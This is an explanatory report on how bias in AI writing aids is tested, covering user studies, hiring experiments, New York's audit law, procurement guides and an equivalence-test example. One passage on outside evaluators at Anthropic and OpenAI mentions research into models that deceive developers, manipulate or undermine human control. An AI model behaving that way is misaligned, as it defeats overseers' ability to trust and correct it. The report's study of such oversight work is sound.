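Several participants described corrections as extra work. One said that autocorrect changes the slang in her texts to friends, and she has to change it back. Another expected "fleek", meaning perfect, to come out as "flake", and said of such tools that "it wasn't built for us". A test that scores only whether the corrected sentence is good English would not measure this extra work. Many of the same people valued writing aids for making them look more professional, so someone may want a correction in a job application that would annoy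 her in a text message.

Participants disagreed about ChatGPT's imitations of African American English (AAE). One gave ChatGPT an "A for effort", while another called the imitation "almost disrespectful" and compared its language to 1970s films with Black characters. Two others wanted AI tools to be able to converse in AAE.

Thirteen interviews can uncover a problem but can't show how common it is. The lead researcher recruited partly through his own social media accounts and group chats, and ten of the 13 participants had at least a bachelor's degree. No comparison group did the same task, so it is also unclear how much of the trouble with slang is specific to Black writers.

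Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English a tool should use in settings such as email, text messages and customer service. Most respondents wanted either Standard American English (SAE) or a switch that let them choose. They preferred SAE for email but were more willing to let the tool detect and match their dialect in text messages. The researchers who steered models towards African American English (AAE) counted every additional AAE continuation as an improvement, but many of these respondents would consider it a fault in a work email.

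A further 228 Black Americans rated continuations of real interviews and tweets without knowing whether each came from a person or a model. On a scale from -2 to 2 for whether the text contained features of African American English (AAE), they gave the interviewees' own words 0.18 and GPT-4o mini's continuations 1.18. Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' AAE is about as authentic as the transcripts, but the much higher score could equally mean that the model exaggerated the dialect, as they acknowledge. Raters leaned slightly towards saying that Llama 3's continuations of tweets mocked Black Americans (0.14, compared with -0.79 for the real tweets).

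These raters were still more favourable than some of the people Basoah and colleagues interviewed. Sandoval and colleagues gave their models two to five separate examples of AAE to imitate, whereas ChatGPT had only the interviewee's own story. The interviewees were also judging imitations of themselves rather than of strangers. A vendor that has outside raters approve its AAE does not yet know whether users will accept it in their own messages.

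### The same suggestions for Indian and American writers

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and one asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 65 of the participants to receive suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The model had the same instructions for everyone and no information about where the writer lived.

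Both groups wrote faster with suggestions. The average time per text fell 35 per cent for Indians, from 278 to 180 seconds, and 30 per cent for Americans, from 232 to 161 seconds. Indians saved about 28 seconds more than Americans, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 85 seconds more for Indians to 30 seconds more for Americans, so the experiment doesn't show which group saved more time.

The paper nevertheless reports greater efficiency gains for Americans. It uses a different measure for this, dividing the writer's speed in words per second by the number of suggestions accepted. Suppose an American and an Indian both write 0.4 words per second with the tool, and the American accepts four suggestions and the Indian five. The American scores 0.10 and the Indian 0.08, even if the Indian was much slower before and gained more from the tool. The measure doesn't subtract the writer's speed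 without the tool, so it can't show how much a suggestion helped.

Indians relied on the tool more, with suggestions supplying 53 per cent of the characters in their finished texts, compared with 42 per cent for Americans. Agarwal and colleagues report that Indians also modified suggestions more often, in 63.5 per cent of texts against 59.4 per cent for Americans, which would mean that the suggestions suited them less well. But the researchers tested this difference by drawing 100 random samples from the same texts and treating each as a new observation, which makes almost any difference look significant. With 144 Indian texts and 116 American ones, the four-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points.

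The evidence on style is stronger. The researchers converted each text into numbers representing its meaning and trained a simple classifier to tell Indian writers from American ones. Its accuracy fell from 90.6 per cent on texts written without suggestions to 83.5 per cent on texts written with them. For the email to the boss, which gave writers no reason to mention a festival or a dish, accuracy fell from 83 to 60 per cent. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55 per cent of the time, so the suggestions had removed most of the difference the trained classifier relied on in those emails. Corrected grammar does not explain the change, because errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

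The researchers measured how far each group's style shifted towards the other's by comparing writers who received suggestions with writers from the other country who did not. Suggestions brought Indians closer to Americans' unassisted style by 0.22 standard deviations and Americans closer to Indians' by 0.12, both small effects. Suggestions also made Americans write more like one another, so part of the shift was towards GPT-4o's style rather than American style.

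One Indian participant writing without AI suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps at Diwali, while a participant with suggestions described a festival of "happiness and warmth" with family gatherings and gifts. The tool's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. Three Indian participants chose sushi with the tool and none did without it, but three texts are too few to prove that the suggestion changed anyone's mind.

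Writers may also mind when a tool's tone differs from their own. *Beyond Fairness Metrics* (Kadoma, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Cornell, reports an experiment in which more than 700 people wrote a message using a writing assistant's suggestions, in either a self-assured or a hesitant style. Those who received hesitant suggestions felt more in control of the message. The style had little effect on whether people felt the assistant was made for someone like them. Participants who did feel this also reported more control and ownership, especially those of minoritised genders. However, the experiment did not assign that feeling at random, so people who already liked the assistant might have rated everything higher.

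### What a test with disabled writers would measure

None of these experiments compared disabled writers with others, although a writing aid may matter more to disabled writers. Someone who speaks through a communication aid has to type her side of a conversation while other people wait. Suggestions that save her 30 seconds may let her answer a question before the subject changes, whereas the same saving hardly matters to an office worker writing about food.

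Speed alone would be a poor measure, because a dyslexic writer might finish an email sooner but overlook a suggestion that changed its meaning. A tester could record each writer saying what the message should convey, then have someone else check the finished text against the recording. Writers who cannot speak could prepare a list of points beforehand instead. Because disabilities affect writing in different ways, it would also make sense to have every participant write both with and without the aid, in random order, and compare each person's two results.

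Disabled writers can also face unwanted corrections. *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026) cites research on Grammarly's inclusive-writing guidance, which flags the word "cripple" even though some disabled people have reclaimed it. A rule meant to protect disabled people from what others write can therefore also flag the words disabled people use for themselves.

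### Suggestions about a job candidate

Liu and colleagues ran their own preregistered experiment (they published the plan in advance) on people who are written about. In total, 672 US adults read two matched résumés for a junior financial analyst job, one from "Jennifer" and one from "John". They then wrote about 150 words on each candidate with the résumés out of sight, using an assistant built on GPT-4o that offered short phrases on request.

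The researchers randomly varied the phrases suggested for Jennifer. One group saw neutral phrases such as "organized and responsible", another saw phrases that fit a stereotype of women, such as "social, friendly and approachable", and a third saw phrases that fit a stereotype of men, such as "confident in financial analysis". John's were always neutral. Participants had to view suggestions at least eight times but could ignore them. They accepted about three-quarters, and roughly 40 per cent of the words in the evaluations came from the assistant.

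| Outcome | Neutral phrases | Stereotypically female | Stereotypically male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy working with Jennifer more | 67% | 71% | 57% |
| Would hire Jennifer | 41.5% | 39.7% | 44.6% |
| Average pay offered to Jennifer | $64,132 | $64,174 | $64,446 |
| Average pay offered to John | $65,116 | $64,845 | $64,802 |

The phrases clearly changed what people wrote, but they had a much weaker effect on decisions. The differences in hiring could easily be due to chance. More participants trusted Jennifer to lead a difficult project after stereotypically male phrases than after stereotypically female ones (98 versus 75, out of about 220 in each group), but the male phrases were not reliably better than neutral ones.

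The pay gap between John and Jennifer was $984 with neutral phrases and $356 with stereotypically male ones. Liu and colleagues describe the gap as eliminated because $356 is not significantly different from zero. As with Textio's p-values, the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish equality. Showing that the phrases narrowed the gap would require comparing the two gaps directly, but the researchers report only separate tests for each group. Their published statistics imply that the gap shrank by $628, with a margin of error of nearly $900, so the narrowing could easily be chance. Half of the $628 came from a lower average offer for John and half from a higher one for Jennifer.

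The clearest effect on participants' judgements was a fall in the share who would rather work with Jennifer, from 67 to 57 per cent, when the assistant offered stereotypically male phrases. Participants also rated her as less warm and friendly. The researchers suggest this may be backlash, the penalty that women can face for seeming assertive.

A simpler explanation is that readers were reacting to an unflattering description. The assistant matched its suggestions to the tone of the sentence, so a participant who began a criticism received a negative phrase. In the stereotypically male version, these phrases included "takes charge too much" and "less approachable in group settings". Readers of such a description might well expect Jennifer to be less pleasant company, and might expect the same of John. The assistant never offered those phrases for John, so the experiment cannot separate this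 reaction from a penalty for an assertive woman. Offering the same phrases for both candidates would have distinguished the two.

Keisha's manager would also know her, whereas these participants had only a résumé and their own notes. They were not professional recruiters, and nobody was actually paid the salaries they proposed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that suggestions can influence how a writer describes a person, some evidence that they influence how much the writer likes that person, and little evidence that they change the person's pay.

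### Readers who suspect AI

A writing aid can also affect how readers judge a writer, even one who never used it. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) call it "perceptual harm" when the appearance of AI use leads to different treatment of different groups. They ran three online experiments, on gender (334 participants), race (334) and nationality (272).

Each participant read press releases attributed to four freelance writers, whose names and photographs signalled their group. People had written all the press releases, but the researchers edited half of them to sound more like AI, for example by changing "friendly villagers" to "affable villagers". Participants rated how likely the text was to be AI-written, how good it was, and how likely they would be to hire the freelancer.

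| Freelancers compared | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|
| Men and women | 42.2% and 35.3% |
| White and Black | 40.2% and 37.2% |
| East Asian and white American | 42.0% and 35.1% |

The difference between men and women was statistically significant and came entirely from the texts edited to sound like AI, while the difference between white and Black freelancers was not significant. The difference by nationality was significant in a simple analysis but not in one that also accounted for writing style. Figures in Kadoma's dissertation show that the estimate barely changed between the two analyses (0.119 and 0.116 on a five-point scale) but became less precise. Writing style therefore doesn't explain the difference by nationality, though the evidence for that difference remains weak.

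Participants who were sure that a person had written the text rated their likelihood of hiring the freelancer at roughly 75 out of 100, while those who were sure that AI had written it rated theirs at about 40. The gap was similar for every group.

However, Kadoma and colleagues measured suspicion and did not assign it at random, so it may not have caused the rejections. A dull press release, for example, could make a reader both suspect AI and reject the freelancer. The researchers also told participants that the freelancers might have used AI, which probably made participants more suspicious than ordinary clients would be.

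Even if suspicion causes the whole drop in hiring ratings, the resulting gap between men and women would be small. Men scored about 0.1 points higher than women on the five-point suspicion scale, and each point was associated with a hiring rating about eight points lower, which gives a gap of less than one point out of 100. The risk is greater for people whose natural style resembles what readers take for AI writing. Chambers and Kelley studied autistic people's writing because detection software may misclassify it. If colleagues make the same mistake, an autistic employee who wrote every word of a report could lose credit for it.

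### When the two kinds of test disagree

The assistant that Agarwal and colleagues built would pass a dataset test that changed only the writer's nationality, because it never received that information and would treat "My favorite food is" the same way whether an Indian or an American had typed it. Yet in the experiment, its suggestions brought Indians' writing closer to Americans' natural style than they brought Americans' writing to Indians'. If an assistant suggests pizza to everyone, for example, it treats all writers equally, but the suggestion better suits those whose favourite food is pizza. A counterfactual pair can't reveal this difference because it gives both writers the same opening and assumes they want to finish it the same way.

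A different dataset test could catch part of the problem. The tester would collect texts that Indians and Americans had written unaided, cut each one off partway, and check how often the tool's suggestion matched what the writer wrote next. A lower match rate for Indians would show that the suggestions fit them less well. It still wouldn't show whether writers reject or accept a poor suggestion.

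The assistant in the hiring experiment is an example of the reverse. When it suggested stereotypically male phrases, it described Jennifer and John differently by design, so it would fail any test that required the same wording for both. But the group that saw those phrases had the smallest pay gap of the three. This illustrates how the two kinds of test could disagree, but it doesn't prove that unequal suggestions made pay fairer, because the change could be due to chance. The phrases came from a prepared list, and the researchers had altered the supervisor's letter that the assistant saw. A product that worked this way might praise a woman's financial analysis even if she was bad at it.

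Readers can also treat two groups alike and still produce unequal results, if a tool makes more mistakes for one of them. In another experiment from Kadoma's dissertation, 207 people watched one-minute clips of talks by South Asian men. Software had given the speakers either an American or an Indian accent, and the subtitles were either accurate or full of errors. Errors lowered viewers' opinions of the speaker and the talk whichever accent they heard. (In a separate check, listeners placed the "American" voices at only 27 on a scale where 100 was fully American, and the Indian voices at 18. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that viewers ignore a strong difference in accent.)

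Bad subtitles could produce unequal results even if viewers penalise all speakers equally for them. If they lower any speaker's score by ten points out of 100, and appear in 30 per cent of talks by one group and 10 per cent of talks by another, the first group loses three points on average and the second loses one. A tool that summarises meetings could have the same effect if it garbles Keisha's contributions more often than Claire's and their manager reads only the summary.

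Habit could make the results diverge further over time. Agarwal's participants wrote four short texts, and Liu's spent about 20 minutes on the whole task. Over a year, an Indian employee might learn to ignore suggestions about Christmas, or she might start writing in the tool's style even when it is switched off. The results would also depend on the model. Both experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that adapted to Indian writers only once their text contained a clue to their background. A newer model that draws on a user's earlier documents might suggest Diwali from the first word, but it might also do so for Indian users who want to write about something else.

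## Who runs the test: company self-audits, audits required by law and outside access

Textio, Axon and OpenAI each designed and ran a bias test of its own product and decided how much to publish. In 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic to audit their own models before release. *Teaching Parrots to See Red* (Shieh and Monroe-White, 2025) reviewed ten of these companies' self-audits: five by Anthropic, two each by Google and Meta, and one by OpenAI.

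The ten audits contained 23 evaluations of bias or discrimination. The reviewers counted 17 that assumed a hostile user, tried to provoke a biased answer or started from openly harmful material such as hate speech. In one example, a user asks for jokes about a Muslim man who uses a wheelchair, and the model should refuse. A model could refuse every such joke and still call an employee named Keisha abrasive when her manager, with no intent to provoke bias, asks for a performance review. The reviewers found almost nothing on real uses in education, creative work or public policy, where people also write with AI.

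The companies also relied heavily on software to score outputs, including tools that rate how toxic a text is. Such a tool would probably not flag "Can come across as abrasive." Scoring one text at a time also misses patterns across many texts, such as a disproportionate number of stories that name the struggling student Juan.

The review covers models from 2023 and early 2024, and it takes some judgement to decide which evaluations assume a hostile user. OpenAI later filled part of the gap by testing stories and cover letters, among other tasks, with swapped user names. But OpenAI ran that test voluntarily and was free to drop race from the version it published in 2026.

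### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. Its Local Law 144 covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, not writing aids. Since July 2023, employers that use such a tool have had to commission an independent audit every year, post a summary on their website and tell candidates about the tool.

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the auditor required by the law as an expert with no financial stake in the employer or the result. But the employer hires the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year. Neither the employer nor the auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's software or training data.

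The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains with an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing each rate by the highest one gives an impact ratio of 1 for men and 0.8 for women. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median in place of the selection rate.

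US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

Comparing how often each group scores above the median can also miss a gap among the top scorers. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, women might be as likely as men to score above the median, yet hardly any might reach the top tenth.

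The law requires ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. It leaves out disability, age and pregnancy. Auditors may also omit any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which often removes Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published up to November 2024. In 83 per cent of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Such gaps can change the impact ratio. Suppose 20 more people had applied in the example without stating their sex, and all 20 were women. If the tool rejected them all, it would have advanced 40 of 120 women, and the impact ratio for women would fall to 0.67. If it advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1.

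Using this method, the researchers calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledged that the missing applicants probably did not all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

Some audits showed little about how the tool affected real applicants. The law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16 per cent of the audit reports relied on it. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the ratios would tend to be similar for every group however biased the tool was. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants.

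One auditor stated in its reports whether a tool had "passed", sometimes when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Compliance and enforcement

In a study by Wright and colleagues, 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

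The other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the tool's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer needed one, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

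Employers with poor results also have a reason not to publish them, since the figures could help someone sue for discrimination, so the published audits may be unusually favourable. In the reports that Wright and colleagues found, 96 per cent of the impact ratios were above 0.8. In the larger collection, 53 per cent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both figures can be correct because a single audit contains many ratios.

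In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, summarises the findings. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department responsible. That department had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department agreed to most of the recommended changes.

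Enforcement had depended largely on complaints, and the department received very few, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool if they do not know the employer used it.

### What carries over to writing aids

New York City's Local Law 144 would not require an audit of an AI writing tool that drafts an employee's annual review, because the tool produces a paragraph rather than a score or ranking. This would be true even if the employee lost a promotion because of the paragraph.

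The impact ratio could still serve as an outcome test. Suppose a company promotes 30 of 200 white employees and 10 of 100 Black employees after a year of reviews written with the aid. The rates are 15 and 10 per cent, and the impact ratio for Black employees is 0.67. As in any outcome test, the tester would also need the ratio for reviews written without the aid.

New York's experience also suggests how to write a rule for writing aids. If each employer can decide whether the rule covers its use of a tool, many will decide that it does not. A law that places duties only on employers leaves the auditor without access to the vendor's system. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register, a ban on replacing old audits with new ones, and a version number for every tool. Version numbers would be especially useful for writing aids because their underlying models can change without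 notice.

### What each kind of access can reveal

An evaluator's access limits what a test can find. The table applies four kinds of access to the tool that drafts Keisha's review.

| Access | What the evaluator could find | What the evaluator could not find |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | Whether drafts for Keisha and Claire differ | Which layer of the product causes the difference |
| Versions without filters or added instructions | Whether a filter hides a bias in the model | What real managers type and which drafts they accept |
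| Logs of real use | How often managers keep, soften or sharpen criticism | Tests that the vendor ran but did not publish |
| Internal records | Whether the vendor repaired the tool using its own test material | What happened to Keisha after the manager filed the review |

Harvey and colleagues had only public access to Amazon's Rufus, which let them find a clear fault but not its cause. Testing a model without its filters can show how likely a fix is to last. If a filter deletes "abrasive" but the model still describes someone named Keisha more harshly, a similar word such as "prickly" may later get past the filter.

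Evaluators can use logs to test for bias only if they can link each log to the employee's group. This linking raises privacy problems that the other kinds of access largely avoid. Someone must also keep the logs. California, for example, now requires police departments to keep first drafts.

Internal records matter most when a vendor claims to have reduced a bias. They could show whether the vendor tested the fix on held-out data, and whether it ran several tests and published only the most favourable result.

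### Terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. These arrangements cover risks such as models that deceive their developers or undermine human control, and the published descriptions do not mention bias in writing tools. The arrangements still show what terms a large AI company will accept for outside access.

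Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. This standard is stricter than requiring that an auditor have no stake in the result, because it also excludes a firm that earns most of its income from the company it audits. The six METR employees with this access use equipment and workspace supplied by Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

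Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they cannot check the conclusions for themselves.

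Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. That reason would rarely justify withholding bias test results, because a competitor could learn little about building a better model from the share of harsh drafts that a writing aid produces for each group.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months with access limited to an agreed scope. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

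NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) makes the same criticism but welcomes the choice of assessors.

The arrangement described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* may be the most useful model for bias testing. Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. An evaluator could examine a vendor's bias tests in the same way, for instance by checking how many stereotypes OpenAI's automated grader misses.

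Outside evaluators need more than access to run a good test. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, also stresses expertise and repeatable tests, EconoTimes reports. Someone must also pay for the test, and an evaluator paid by the vendor risks losing future work if it reports a bad result. Large buyers could share the cost instead, but they would still need the vendor's agreement to see anything beyond the public product.

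### What public buyers ask vendors

Buyers can demand evidence before they sign a contract. The Washington, DC, Office of Contracting and Procurement's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Procurement Handbook* (2025) includes a form for vendors to report what biases their tool has, and the form lists disability alongside race and gender. It also has a question about whether customers can stay on the current version of the model after an update, which would help buyers repeat a test.

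Another question is whether the vendor or an independent party has studied the system's "bias, accuracy, or disparate impact". A vendor that has measured only accuracy can truthfully answer yes. In the handbook's sample form, an invented vendor answers yes after admitting that it has not evaluated one potential bias. The handbook also calls for methods and results, so a careful buyer could notice that bias had not been studied. But for tools that draft memos, it suggests measuring editing time and compliance with the agency's writing standards, and neither measure would show whether the tool produces harsher drafts for Keisha than for Claire.

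The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Bias and Fairness Guidebook* is more demanding. It tells state agencies to ask which groups the vendor tested, how large each sample was and how customers can run their own tests. It warns agencies not to rely solely on vendors' claims and recommends contracts that let agencies run their own tests and end the contract if the vendor cannot fix a bias.

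The guidebook's statistical advice is weaker. One of its example thresholds accepts a p-value of 0.05 or more, which is easier to achieve with a small test than with a large one. The guidebook also limits differences in error rates to five percentage points, which helps, but its measures suit systems that approve or reject people. An agency buying a writing aid would first have to decide what counts as an error in a paragraph.

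### The law in late 2026

A 2024 Colorado law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", but it never took effect in that form. Its replacement, SB 26-189, became law in May 2026 and applies from 1 January 2027. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and covers only automated technology used for "consequential decisions". A tool that only drafts a review may well fall outside it.

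EPIC, a US privacy group, criticises the loss of testing requirements and risk management programmes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. However, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), developers and the companies using their systems cannot shift responsibility for discrimination claims by contract. A vendor could therefore face a claim over bias that the law did not require it to look for.

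Since January 2026, employers in Illinois violate civil rights law if their use of AI in employment decisions has a discriminatory effect, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. The law covers generative AI, so it could apply to a writing aid whose drafts influence promotions. Connecticut's rules for employment tools, which take effect in October 2027, do not require audits, but courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. This gives employers a reason to test, though a weak test may also persuade a court that does not examine it closely.

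The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide or deploy AI systems. A company that substantially modifies another firm's model can take on both providers' and deployers' duties, which could affect vendors of writing aids. Raman and colleagues noted in 2025 that the Act contains rules against discrimination but its criteria for high-risk systems emphasise health and safety.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it harms one group more and the employer cannot justify it. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so employees can still bring these claims under the Civil Rights Act, but they can expect less help from the government.

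### The objection that equal results require distorted outputs

Critics argue that these laws push companies to falsify results. A December 2025 executive order on state AI laws gave Colorado's original act as its example, saying the act might force models to produce false outputs to avoid different results for different groups. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act and, according to CFO Dive, called the term "algorithmic discrimination" unconstitutionally vague. A vendor that does not know which differences are unlawful might try to remove them all.

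Wright and colleagues note that employers and developers have a strong incentive to aim for an impact ratio of 0.8, even though New York does not require it. A vendor could reach that figure by adding points to one group's scores. Similarly, the vendor of a writing aid could make the tool add praise to every review of a Black employee, regardless of what the manager wrote in the notes.

An example in Virginia's guidebook shows how pursuing equality without enough attention to accuracy can leave one group with a much less accurate model. The guidebook compares a model that is 90 per cent accurate overall and 80 per cent accurate for one group with a model that is 85 per cent accurate overall and 84 per cent accurate for that group, and calls the second fairer. If there are two groups of equal size, the first model must be 100 per cent accurate for the other group and the second 86 per cent.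 Choosing the second model would therefore raise accuracy by four points for one group and lower it by fourteen for the other.

Raman and colleagues offer one way to avoid this pressure. They would require companies to evaluate their systems and disclose information about them, but would not prescribe equal outcomes, because what is fair depends on how people use the system. They acknowledge that disclosure does not guarantee action, and the small number of audits posted in New York suggests that even getting disclosure can be difficult.

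The objection also applies much less to tests that hold the facts constant. If Keisha and Claire have identical notes, a vendor can give them equally favourable reviews without falsifying anything. Unearned praise for Keisha alone would make the two drafts differ, and checking each draft against the notes would catch a vendor that flattered both women.

For some biases, the same fix makes a tool more accurate and its treatment of groups more equal. If software that transcribes police recordings makes more mistakes with African American English, reducing those mistakes would narrow the gap between groups and make the reports more accurate.

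## A test that could show a bias has been reduced

Suppose a vendor announces that its writing assistant "no longer rewrites African American English". Version 4 often changed the grammar of African American English (AAE) sentences when the user asked only for a spelling check. The vendor says version 5 does this no more often to AAE sentences than to matching sentences in Standard American English (SAE). The vendor and the results are hypothetical, but the calculations would be the same for a real product. Keisha's employer is thinking of buying version 5 and wants to know what evidence to ask for.

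### A claim that can fail

The announcement doesn't define rewriting or specify how close to equal the two rates have to be, so the vendor could defend the announcement whatever a test found. A testable claim would be: "When a user asks version 5 to correct spelling only, it changes the wording or grammar of AAE sentences and matched SAE sentences at rates less than three percentage points apart." This specifies the version, the task, the groups and the measure. The three points are the equivalence margin, the largest gap that will count as negligible.

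Whether a tool should change a user's grammar depends on the task. Sandoval and colleagues found that many AAE speakers want SAE in a work email. But a user who asks for a spelling check has not asked for different grammar, so changing it is a mistake in either dialect.

One test pair might be "She be checking teh invoices" and "She usually checks teh invoices". The assistant should change only "teh" in each sentence. If it returns "She is checking the invoices", it has rewritten the AAE sentence and changed its meaning from a habit to something happening now. Software can compare each output with the correct answer, so the test doesn't need a language model as a grader.

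AAE speakers should write the sentences, based on what they would write at work, and people who know both dialects should write the SAE versions, changing only the dialect. The vendor can't use the tweets from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, because their source allows only non-commercial academic use. An independent evaluator should keep the pairs from the vendor until version 5 is final, because a vendor that keeps adjusting its tool and rerunning the same test will probably pass eventually, partly by luck. The steering researchers also used their test set only once.

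The evaluator also has to justify the margin. For an employee who writes in AAE and checks 200 sentences a week, a gap of three percentage points means six more unwanted rewrites a week. AAE speakers who use such tools should help decide whether that is negligible. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) suggests that researchers with no practical basis for choosing a margin use the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect. That would be a poor rule for vendors, because a smaller sample would allow them a wider margin.

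Testers must set the margin before they see the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of how automated graders change between versions, derived its margins from its own data, so it claims only to rule out effects larger than those margins, not to prove equivalence.

### Two one-sided tests

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming there is no gap, so Textio's high p-values were weak evidence of equal treatment. In an equivalence test, the vendor has to produce enough evidence to reject the assumption that the gap is at least as large as the margin.

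The usual method, which Lakens explains, is to run two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a rewrite rate for AAE sentences that is three or more points higher than for SAE sentences, and the other checks the reverse. The assistant must pass both. If each test has a 5 per cent error rate, this is the same as requiring the whole 90 per cent interval for the gap to lie between -3 and +3. The interval is 90 per cent rather than 95 because it leaves out 5 per cent at each end.

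*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) proposes this approach for audits of car insurance prices. A company passes if the interval lies entirely within the margin and fails if it lies entirely outside. If the interval crosses the margin, the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass, so a vendor could not pass just by running a test too small to give a clear result.

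With enough data, a tool can pass even if its gap is statistically significant. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether 12 models' scores in the two languages differed by less than ten points. All 12 passed, although four had statistically significant gaps of at most 4.8 points. A ten-point margin would be much too wide for the writing assistant, because it would allow nearly 20 extra rewrites a week.

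### How many pairs the test needs

The required number of pairs depends on the margin and on d, the share of pairs in which the assistant rewrites one sentence but not the other. If there is no true gap, the number is roughly

n = 10.8 × d / margin²

The 10.8 is (1.645 + 1.645)². The first 1.645 gives a tool whose true gap equals the margin at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. The second gives a tool with no gap a 90 per cent chance of passing.

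| Margin | Pairs needed if d is 5% | Pairs needed if d is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 220 | 430 |
| 3 points | 600 | 1,200 |
| 2 points | 1,350 | 2,700 |
| 1 point | 5,400 | 10,800 |

A tool with a small but acceptable gap needs a larger test. If d is 10 per cent and the true gap is one point, it is only two points below the three-point margin, and the evaluator needs about 2,100 pairs for the same 90 per cent chance of a pass. Suppose the evaluator collects 2,400 to be safe.

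The formula is an approximation that works badly when very few pairs differ. *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions* (Tango, 1998) gives a better method for paired yes-or-no results. In simulations with 30 pairs, tests using simpler formulas wrongly accepted a treatment as equivalent in up to 18.7 per cent of trials, when the intended rate was 5 per cent. The error rate with Tango's method stayed close to or below 5 per cent. Under this method, a tool would need 88 pairs to pass with a margin of three points, even if it treated both sentences alike in every pair.

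### The result for version 5

The evaluator runs version 5 on all 2,400 pairs and counts four kinds of result.

| | SAE sentence rewritten | SAE sentence left alone |
|---|---|---|
| AAE sentence rewritten | 168 | 132 |
| AAE sentence left alone | 108 | 1,992 |

Version 5 rewrote 300 AAE sentences (12.5 per cent) and 276 SAE sentences (11.5 per cent), a gap of one percentage point. In 240 pairs it rewrote only one of the two sentences, so d is 10 per cent. The standard error of the gap is √((d - gap²)/n), which is 0.65 points, and the 90 per cent interval runs from -0.1 to 2.1 points, so version 5 passes.

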